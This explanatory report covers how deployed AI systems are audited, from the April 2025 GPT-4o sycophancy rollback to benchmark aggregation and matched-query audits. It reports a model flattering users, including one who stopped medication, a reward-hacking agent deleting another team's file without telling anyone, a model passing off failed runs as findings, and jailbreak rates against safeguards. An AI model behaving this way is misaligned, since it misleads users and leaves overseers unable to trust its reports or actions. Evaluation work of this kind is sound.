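# Auditing deployed AI systems: how evidence from tests and individual experiences is combined, by whom, and to what end

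## What it means to evaluate a deployed system

Evaluating a deployed AI system means studying how it behaves in real use and how it affects people. The system is built around a model, a trained program that turns an input, such as a question or a loan application, into an output. It also includes the product that people see, its settings, the users and the procedures they follow. Developers evaluate their own systems, and customers, regulators, researchers and journalists evaluate them too. They use tests, records of use and accounts from individual people. Combining this evidence is often the hard part, because different sources can support different conclusions.

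### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One adjustment concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited flattery.

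Users soon began to post screenshots. CNN (2025) quoted one user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT told them that this was "not 'wrong'". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication, and ChatGPT warmly congratulated them. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, mentions a reply that praised a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. The screenshots were not a representative sample of ChatGPT's replies, because some of the prompts were plainly jokes and people post replies that will amuse or alarm others. But they all showed ChatGPT being too approving. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day, and on Tuesday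 it announced the rollback.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. In the second, published on 2 May, it described the tests it had run before the release. Results from its "offline" evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, the industry's word for telling users what they appear to want to hear, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

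Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less favorable account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected to the update and opened an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy, but the update had won the A/B test and its users were more likely to return each day. OpenAI, however, wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both the company had a warning before release and gave it less weight than users' measured preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also sycophantic, so the rollback removed the worst of the problem but not all of it.

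### Models and systems, benchmarks and audits

The Sunday-night repair illustrates the difference between a model and a deployed system, since it changed ChatGPT's behaviour before OpenAI had replaced the model. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared leaked copies of the old and new system prompts and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. The old wording seemed to explain the flattery, but OpenAI later said it was not the cause, and Willison added a correction. People outside the company can find it very difficult to tell which layer of a system has produced a behaviour.

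A year later the reverse happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code, a programming assistant, to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to be brief. The API, which gives other developers direct access to the same models, worked as before. Tests run through the API would therefore have missed the problems that programmers were rightly complaining about.

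*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines audits as evaluations of "performance relative to expected behavior" within a broader process of accountability. The expectation may come from a law, a contract or the maker's own advertising. The auditor gathers whatever evidence will show whether the system meets it, for the benefit of someone other than the maker. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, are meant for comparing models, but their scores may be part of that evidence.

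An audit's result can depend on the settings chosen. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99% for public safety work, and the ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) uses the dispute to argue for auditing systems in actual rather than optimal conditions. Results at 80% and at 99% could each be correct for that threshold. To learn which described the deployed system, someone would have had to find out what thresholds police departments used.

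Most measurement does not cover the full system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3% the full system.

### Why some problems appear only in use

People put general-purpose systems to uses that the developer did not plan for. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for it far more than they had a year earlier. An observer might have anticipated this from Reddit posts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a forum about ChatGPT, which found that mentions of therapy, companionship and emotional support rose substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper adds that such posts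 cannot establish how common this use was.

Personalisation is another reason. A system that stores earlier conversations may answer the same question differently for two people. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester with a new account will not see those cases. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues pointed out in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) that one strange recommendation from a personalised site could have any number of causes. An audit needs to explain widespread patterns, which one person's trials are unlikely to reveal.

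A deployed system also includes software other than the model. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic began to send some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Two other bugs overlapped with this one. Users on different platforms saw different symptoms and many saw none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other, and the company's evaluations did not capture the decline. A test of one component can miss all the kinds of integration fault that Davis and colleagues distinguish: those between components, between a system and its environment, and between several systems.

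Systems also change after they are tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training, so a score from one month might describe a model that nobody was using the next. Even without an update, a system can behave differently in a long conversation than in a short one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI acknowledged its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations, which a test made of single questions would not show.

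### Who evaluates, and how many people are affected

An evaluator may be a first, second or third party. The first party develops or operates the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A second party is an organisation that uses it as a customer, such as a hospital system that buys software to draft appointment notes. A third party is an outsider, such as a nonprofit that investigates a bank's loan algorithm. Dai and colleagues use the terms this way, but usage varies. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the developer's own contractors, including the large consulting firms, as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors under contract to the organisation "external" and reserves "third-party" for those it has not hired. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would also call a paid consultant a third party. It is therefore safer to ask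 who chose and paid the auditor than to rely on the label.

The affected population is everyone who uses the system or is subject to its decisions, whether or not they report anything. A count of complaints means very little without the size of this population. If ten people complain in one month that a loan system treated them unfairly, the complaint rate is one in twenty with 200 applicants and five in a million with two million. If complaints rise from ten to twenty while applications rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the count doubles but the rate stays at one in a thousand. These rates measure complaints rather than harm, because many people with good reason to complain will stay silent and some complaints will be mistaken.

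At ChatGPT's scale, intuition is a poor guide to both how common a problem is and how many people it affects. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so screenshots from ten users would have represented one user in 50 million. But a very small share can still be many people. Later that year, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people.

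The share affected by a fault also depends on whether an evaluation counts requests or users. If a fault strikes 1% of requests at random, a person who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's routing error affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The errors also clustered by user. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than an average would suggest.

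### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen propose a standing arrangement for collecting complaints of this kind, which they call aggregated individual reporting, or AIR. It concerns one evaluated system, has an affected population that may submit reports, and has an administrator, the body that collects and interprets them. Their definition has three parts:

1. Members of the affected population report specific experiences with the system.
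2. The administrator combines and interprets the reports over time, with the aim of describing the system's behaviour in detail.
3. Certain results of that evaluation lead the administrator to act.

Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, usually meet only the first condition, because the developer fixes each flaw and does nothing more with it. Dai and colleagues give four examples of the full arrangement, though the loan case is hypothetical and the ChatGPT case is speculative.

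| System | Administrator | Result that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the United States | Federal health agencies (third party) | Unusually frequent reports of one side effect | Further investigation, public notice |
| A bank's loan algorithm | A nonprofit (third party) | A subgroup with disproportionate harm | Evidence for a discrimination case |
| An AI medical scribe | A hospital system (second party) | Recurring errors of clinical importance | Feedback to the maker, guidance for clinicians |
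| ChatGPT | OpenAI (first party) | Widespread, dangerous behaviour | Rollback and post-mortem |

Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism for aggregated individual reporting (AIR) that covered an AI system in mainstream use. In April 2025 the social network X did part of this work by accident, when likes and reposts pushed similar complaints about flattery by OpenAI's model to the top, where the company was very likely to see them. Dai and colleagues consider this lucky because the flattery was funny, easy to reproduce and visible to nearly everyone. A dull fault that affected only a small group would not have spread.

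In March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was showing them the mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and that a default model that pushed back against delusions arrived only in August. Better aggregation might have shortened that delay, but Dai and colleagues concede that such delusions are probably a harder problem than a bad update, which OpenAI could roll back.

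The third part of the definition, action, links AIR to older ideas of accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) says an agent is accountable only if others can demand information from it, discuss that information with it, and impose a sanction. Reports and aggregation supply information, but a nonprofit with a sound finding still has to rely on someone else for the sanction, perhaps a court or the press. A first party can change the system at once, but it can also ignore what it has learned.

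### Where algorithm audits come from

Algorithm auditing grew out of field studies of discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document how often discrimination occurred, when the law gave them few tools beyond persuasion. Vecchione and colleagues describe community self-surveys, in which residents did the interviewing. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which people posed as tenants or buyers, and the results influenced federal policy. Because two human testers always differ in more than race, researchers moved towards letters and résumés, which they could control. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and applicants whose names suggested that they were Black received markedly fewer calls back. This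 method is more rigorous, but most such studies stop at the invitation to interview and so miss the discrimination that occurs after it.

Sandvig and colleagues applied the method to internet platforms in 2014. Their opening example was SABRE, a flight reservation system whose owner, American Airlines, ranked its own flights favourably until US regulators ordered disclosure of the ranking criteria in 1984. They doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose behaviour depends on data as much as on code, and described ways to test from outside with real users, automated queries, false accounts or paid helpers. Housing audits had estimated discrimination among landlords in general, but an audit of a platform would examine a single company, such as Google, and they expected companies to resist. Researchers were already studying commercial systems. In 2013, according to lecture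 slides from Penn HCI, a university research group, Latanya Sweeney found that Google advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names. Later, the *Gender Shades* audit compared commercial face analysis products across demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit it with exposing a gap in the US government's regular tests of face recognition, which for years had not measured such differences; Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. *AI auditing* (2024) documents similar work now done by journalists, law firms and civil society groups.

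### The kinds of evidence

Someone evaluating a deployed system can draw on batteries of tests, outside audits, individual reports, usage logs and incident databases. To interpret test results, they need to know which version and settings the testers used, what the tests left out, and how the testers combined many scores into one verdict. For an audit, they need to know what the auditor could see, which standard the auditor applied, and who paid for the work. For individual reports, they first need to know who could have reported and how many of those people did.

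Usage logs include people who never complain, but normally only the operator can read them, and the findings depend heavily on what the operator looks for. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations with Claude into clusters, can find uses that nobody expected, though the users in those conversations may not have thought anything had gone wrong. Incident databases, which are public catalogues of harmful events drawn mostly from news reports, cover many systems. Comparing two systems by their entries requires knowing how many people used each and how closely reporters were watching.

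## Combining many tests into one judgement

A buyer comparing new models may have dozens of test results for each. To combine these into one judgement, someone has to choose which tests to include, put scores with different units on a common scale, and decide how much each should count. These choices can change which model ranks first, even when everyone accepts the individual scores.

### HELM and the mean win rate

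*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which researchers at Stanford University released in 2022, was an early attempt to do this systematically. It starts from scenarios, each of which combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about encyclopedia articles in English. The researchers paired each of 16 core scenarios with seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 resulting combinations and published the full grid, so readers could see which 14 were missing.

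A grid of that size is hard to use for choosing between models, so HELM also ranked them by mean win rate. In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it outscores:

win rate = (number of other models outscored) ÷ (number of models − 1)

A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it outscores in a scenario, averaged over all the scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) analyses a version of HELM with 37 models, so a model that outscored 27 of its 36 rivals in a scenario would get 0.75 for it. The paper identifies this method as a Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. In HELM, the scenarios take the place of the voters.

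The method avoids the problem of units because it uses only the order of the models in each scenario. But it discards the margins, so a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by forty points. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A beats model B in three of five scenarios. With only these two models, A has a mean win rate of 0.6 and B has 0.4. Then someone adds a third model, C.

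| Model | Place in scenarios 1–3 | Place in scenarios 4–5 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | (3 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| B | Second | First | (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.7 |
| C | Third | Second | (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

Adding C puts B in first place, though A still beats B in three of the five scenarios and neither model has changed. The order reverses because C beats A twice but never beats B. A developer could in principle raise its own model's rank by also submitting a weaker model with similar strengths.

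Averaging the scores themselves would prevent this, because C's results would not affect A's average or B's. But the ranking would then depend on how widely scores vary on each test. If scores run from 20 to 90 on one test and from 85 to 88 on another, the first test will largely determine the ranking, whether or not anyone thinks it more important.

HELM's designers intended it to grow, and *VHELM* (2024) extended the approach to models that also take images, still reporting a mean win rate. HELM-lite cut the suite to ten scenarios, covering subjects such as medicine, law, translation and mathematics, to make it cheaper to run. Developers can train on public test sets, deliberately or by accident, and no method of averaging can correct for scores that come from memorised answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) studied this problem by training "cheating"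 models on the test sets of all ten HELM-lite scenarios.

Composite indexes now serve much of the purpose that HELM's ranking once did. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering version, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. Another composite, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Astra fourth, with 61.2 points to Fable 5.1's 65.7. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* takes these figures from the table OpenAI published at the launch. The two indexes can disagree without either containing an error because each averages its own choice of tests.

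The tests also vary in quality. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in its latest reviews, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four more.

### Ratings from votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, does without a fixed set of questions. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor chooses the more helpful answer. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from contests between pairs. If models i and j have ratings R(i) and R(j), then

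P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) ÷ 400))

The operators choose the ratings that make the votes they received most probable. Only the gap between two ratings has meaning. If there is no gap, voters would be equally likely to prefer either model. If the top model leads the runner-up by 10 points, voters would prefer it 51.4% of the time. That figure rises to 64% for a gap of 100 points and 91% for 400.

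The formula assumes that one number can describe each model's strength against every opponent. When that is false, the formula can produce the same reversal as the mean win rate. If each of the five scenarios above counts as one contest between each pair of models, B wins seven contests, A wins six and C wins two. Bradley-Terry ranks models by total wins when every pair meets equally often, so B comes first again. The fitted ratings give A about a 42% chance of beating B, although A won three of their five contests.

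Ratings also depend on who votes. Voters choose to visit the site, and they judge answers to whatever they feel like asking. They may not be able to tell whether a confident answer is correct, and they may prefer flattery, as the users who rated the April 2025 version of GPT-4o apparently did. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. A high rating is good evidence that these visitors like a model's answers, but a hospital that wants accurate appointment notes would need other evidence.

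*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a different problem, an undisclosed Arena policy that let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough under the rating formula to raise an even chance of winning to 64%. The researchers then submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or only slightly different.

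When a company tests identical versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating, the gain comes entirely from selecting the luckiest result, since each rating is based on a limited number of votes. If the ratings of ten identical models scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest will be about 31 points too high on average. Bradley-Terry estimates rely on an unbiased sample of results, and withholding the nine lower scores violates that condition.

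The Arena's operators rejected the criticism. They invited all companies to submit more models, and said that it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more than another. This is reasonable when the versions really differ, because a company that tests ten and releases the best may well be releasing a better product. But the highest of several scores is still partly luck, even if every company is free to submit more models. Publishing the number of versions tested, or rating the chosen version only on new votes, would do more to address this.

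### What averages leave out

Even a fair average can poorly describe what people experience. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how unreliably a model with a good average score can behave. The team, which works at Google, wrote 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family set the same task but differ in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models, including Google's own, answered every question six times.

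Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its usual single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of the six attempts include at least one correct answer, so a benchmark that allows four tries would give the model 100%. The chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is only 33%, because just five of the 15 possible picks avoid the wrong answer. The main measure in *Humanity's First Exam* multiplies this last figure across the four questions in a family, which gives the probability that all 16 answers, four to each question, are correct.

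| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

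Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right. Some widening is inevitable because small error rates compound over 16 answers. But if Opus's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 23% of the time (0.912¹⁶). It does so 63% of the time, so its errors are concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Someone whose work keeps raising a question that the model always gets wrong would meet the same failure every day, while most other users would never see it.

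These figures do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the collection leans towards known weaknesses. On the 136 original questions from which the families grew, individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested the raters for consistency over repeated attempts. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions are harmless, which lowered Opus's result by 4.4 points. A buyer who considers a refusal less serious than a wrong answer might count refusals differently.

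The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* take about a minute each. Epoch AI has tried models on longer pieces of its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

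GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experiment like this can satisfy many of the criteria, such as those for working code or a clear layout, and still be worthless because its conclusion is wrong. The criteria a model meets may also be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

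Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round, which included newer ones, met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. Epoch's trials are small and specific to one employer, so they don't establish how well the models would do at office work in general. They show that a model can lead a composite index and still fall short of a particular workplace's requirements.

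The gap between partial credit and finished work also appears in a sales benchmark from the software company Rox. According to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), most leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but completed only about 30% of the tasks in full. Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, but the pattern is plausible. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time.

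Some evaluators avoid partial credit. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and credits them only when human judges find the work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. This measure is closer to what a client pays for, but it misses some progress, because an agent that improves from useless to nearly acceptable still scores zero.

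### Separate failure rates

Safety testers have particular reason to distrust averages, because good behaviour in one area does not cancel out harm in another. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covering 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Each model has a page with a separate failure rate for each hazard tested. Attempts to get round the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's page lists failure rates of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users.

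One of the benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an agent meets a task's scoring criteria by cheating instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

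A difference that large is informative however the scenarios are weighted. Smaller rates are harder to interpret, because each is an average over the 25 scenarios. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in all of them, or from one that never cheats in 24 and always cheats in the other. A company could use the second agent safely if the company's work never resembled that one scenario, but could expect cheating every time it did. To tell the two agents apart, the company would need the results for each scenario as well as the overall rate for the hazard.

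### One score or a profile

One argument for a single score is that an organisation awarding a contract has to choose one system, even when the test results fill a table of 98 cells. If the evaluator does not combine the results, the buyer will do so informally, perhaps by remembering the most striking number, and nobody else will be able to check how. With a published formula, others can at least criticise the weights. The formula also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the tests on which its model came first.

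An overall score is also less affected by chance, because it rests on all the questions in a battery, while each line of a profile rests on only some of them. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 families, but only 18 are in reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra's 88.9% in that category has a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 100%, which includes the results of most of the models tested. Someone who looks through a long profile for a model's worst category will often pick one where the model was just unlucky.

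No set of weights suits every buyer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall, 73.7% to 68.9%. Fable's lead is larger on reading photographs and charts, 62.4% to 47.9%. But Hydrogen leads on calculations and sorting in text, 93.3% to 83.3%, and a firm that needs only those tasks would probably do better to ignore the overall ranking. The intervals overlap here too, so the firm should run its own trial before relying on a ten-point gap.

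Choosing what to include is also a form of weighting, since anything left out has a weight of zero. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their composite has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance and law. They left out government and real estate because they wanted the domains where they expect advanced models to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A city council could learn little from that ranking about how well the models handle benefit claims, and a software firm that bought the top-ranked model might find it poorly suited to its work.

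For most purchases, it is better to set minimum requirements first and rank only the models that meet them. A company that wanted an agent to work unsupervised might rule out any model that cheats in more than 5% of Gray Swan's runs. That would exclude Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%, however well it did at mathematics, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1%. The company could then weight the remaining tests to suit its own work. The 5% limit is also a judgement, but the company can state and defend it before seeing which model ranks first.

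Buyers who try a model on their own tasks may not even need the final ranking. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. The model was still failing the other tasks, but its average across tasks did not matter to a decision about charts.

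## Testing a live system from outside

Benchmark scores seldom show whether a product treats its users equally. People outside the company can study this by sending the product matched queries, running automated accounts that imitate users, or analysing records of past decisions. The conclusions they can draw depend on which factors the method holds constant.

### Matched queries

In a matched-query audit, the auditor sends a system pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the outputs. To test software that screens job applications, an auditor could proceed as follows:

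1. Write a set of realistic applications, some strong and some weak.
2. Make two copies of each. Give one a name more common among Black applicants and the other a name more common among white applicants.
3. Submit both copies in fresh sessions a few moments apart, in random order, so that an update or an earlier query is unlikely to affect only one of them.
4. Repeat each submission several times if the software can answer the same input differently.
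5. Compare how often the software rejects each version.

The applications differ only in the name, so a consistent difference in rejections must come from the name. Field studies of hiring could not match applications this closely, because two identical résumés would have made an employer suspicious. Names are still an imperfect stand-in for race, since they can also suggest age or social class. The result also applies only to the kind of applications the auditor wrote, and it does not show how many real applicants the software has rejected because of their names.

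Researchers have also tested whether chatbots respond differently to users with different names. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to users with names associated with women. Someone who received one of these recommendations could not have known whether their name influenced it. Comparing results across many names can reveal the pattern, but it cannot establish whether a film recommendation harmed anyone.

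Some audits have no natural pair to compare. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) uses neutral prompts to measure gender and skin-tone bias in two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. If an auditor asks for pictures of a doctor and gets mostly men, the result has to be compared with a baseline, such as the share of men among real doctors or an even split. The choice of baseline can decide whether the generator appears biased.

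### Automated accounts

To study how a site adapts to the people who use it, researchers write programs, called sock puppets, that impersonate users. A program might open two accounts at the same time, from similar devices in the same place, and give them browsing histories that differ only in whether they include expensive or cheap holidays. Both accounts then search for the same hotel at the same moment, and the auditor compares the prices. Two more accounts with identical histories show how much results vary for other reasons, such as the company testing a new design on some users. If the first two accounts' results differ by more than that, their browsing histories are the likely cause.

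These audits can isolate the effect of an account's history, but few real people have a history as tidy as a scripted one, and the auditor does not know how many users are in a similar position. Sites may forbid automated accounts in their terms of service and block accounts that look automated, although some laws give researchers a right of access.

### Decision records

An auditor can study a system without intervening by using records of decisions that a bank, court or employer has already made and comparing people whose records are similar. This usually means fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the outcome varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The results describe real users and cover the whole procedure, including any staff who overrule the software. But if two groups still have different outcomes after the auditor adjusts for the other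 recorded characteristics, the reason could be discrimination or something missing from the records.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Auditors also have to decide whether a difference is more than chance, and who has to prove it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero. For a lender that must treat two groups alike, it could be

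g = |denial rate of group 1 − denial rate of group 2| − allowed gap

The auditor then chooses a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless there is strong evidence against it. If the null is that the lender complies (g ≤ 0), the auditor must show a violation, and the lender benefits from releasing as little data as possible. If the null is that the lender does not comply (g > 0), the lender must show that the gap is small enough, so it has a reason to share data. The auditor must also decide how much risk of a false accusation to accept, and make assumptions about where the cases came from, for example that test applications resemble real ones.

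When the lender has to prove compliance, the number of applicants it needs depends heavily on the size of the allowed gap. Suppose it denies 10% of applicants in both groups. It needs about 620 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of proving, at the 5% significance level, that the gap is under five percentage points, and about 3,900 from each to prove that the gap is under two points.

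New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they do not specify a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. An auditor who takes fairness as the null hypothesis and keeps asking for data until the result is significant may never finish if the tool is fair.

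People may disagree about the requirement itself. COMPAS is a tool used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend high risk more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in both groups. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that an auditing tool confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

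A made-up example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows how this is possible. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk, so each label carries the same risk in both groups. The tool labels 600 people high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. It therefore labels 43% of the people who do not reoffend as high risk in the first group, but 11% in the second. An auditor who picked the measure after seeing the data could conclude either that the tool treats the groups equally or that it does not.

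### How many cases an audit needs

An audit with too few cases will usually miss a real difference. The number required depends on the two rates, the significance level (the accepted chance of a false alarm) and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For two groups of equal size with denial rates p₁ and p₂, a 5% significance level and 80% power, a standard approximation is

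cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For denial rates of 10% and 15%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. With only 100 per group, the auditor would detect the difference about 19% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rates are equal.

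| Audit | Cases needed |
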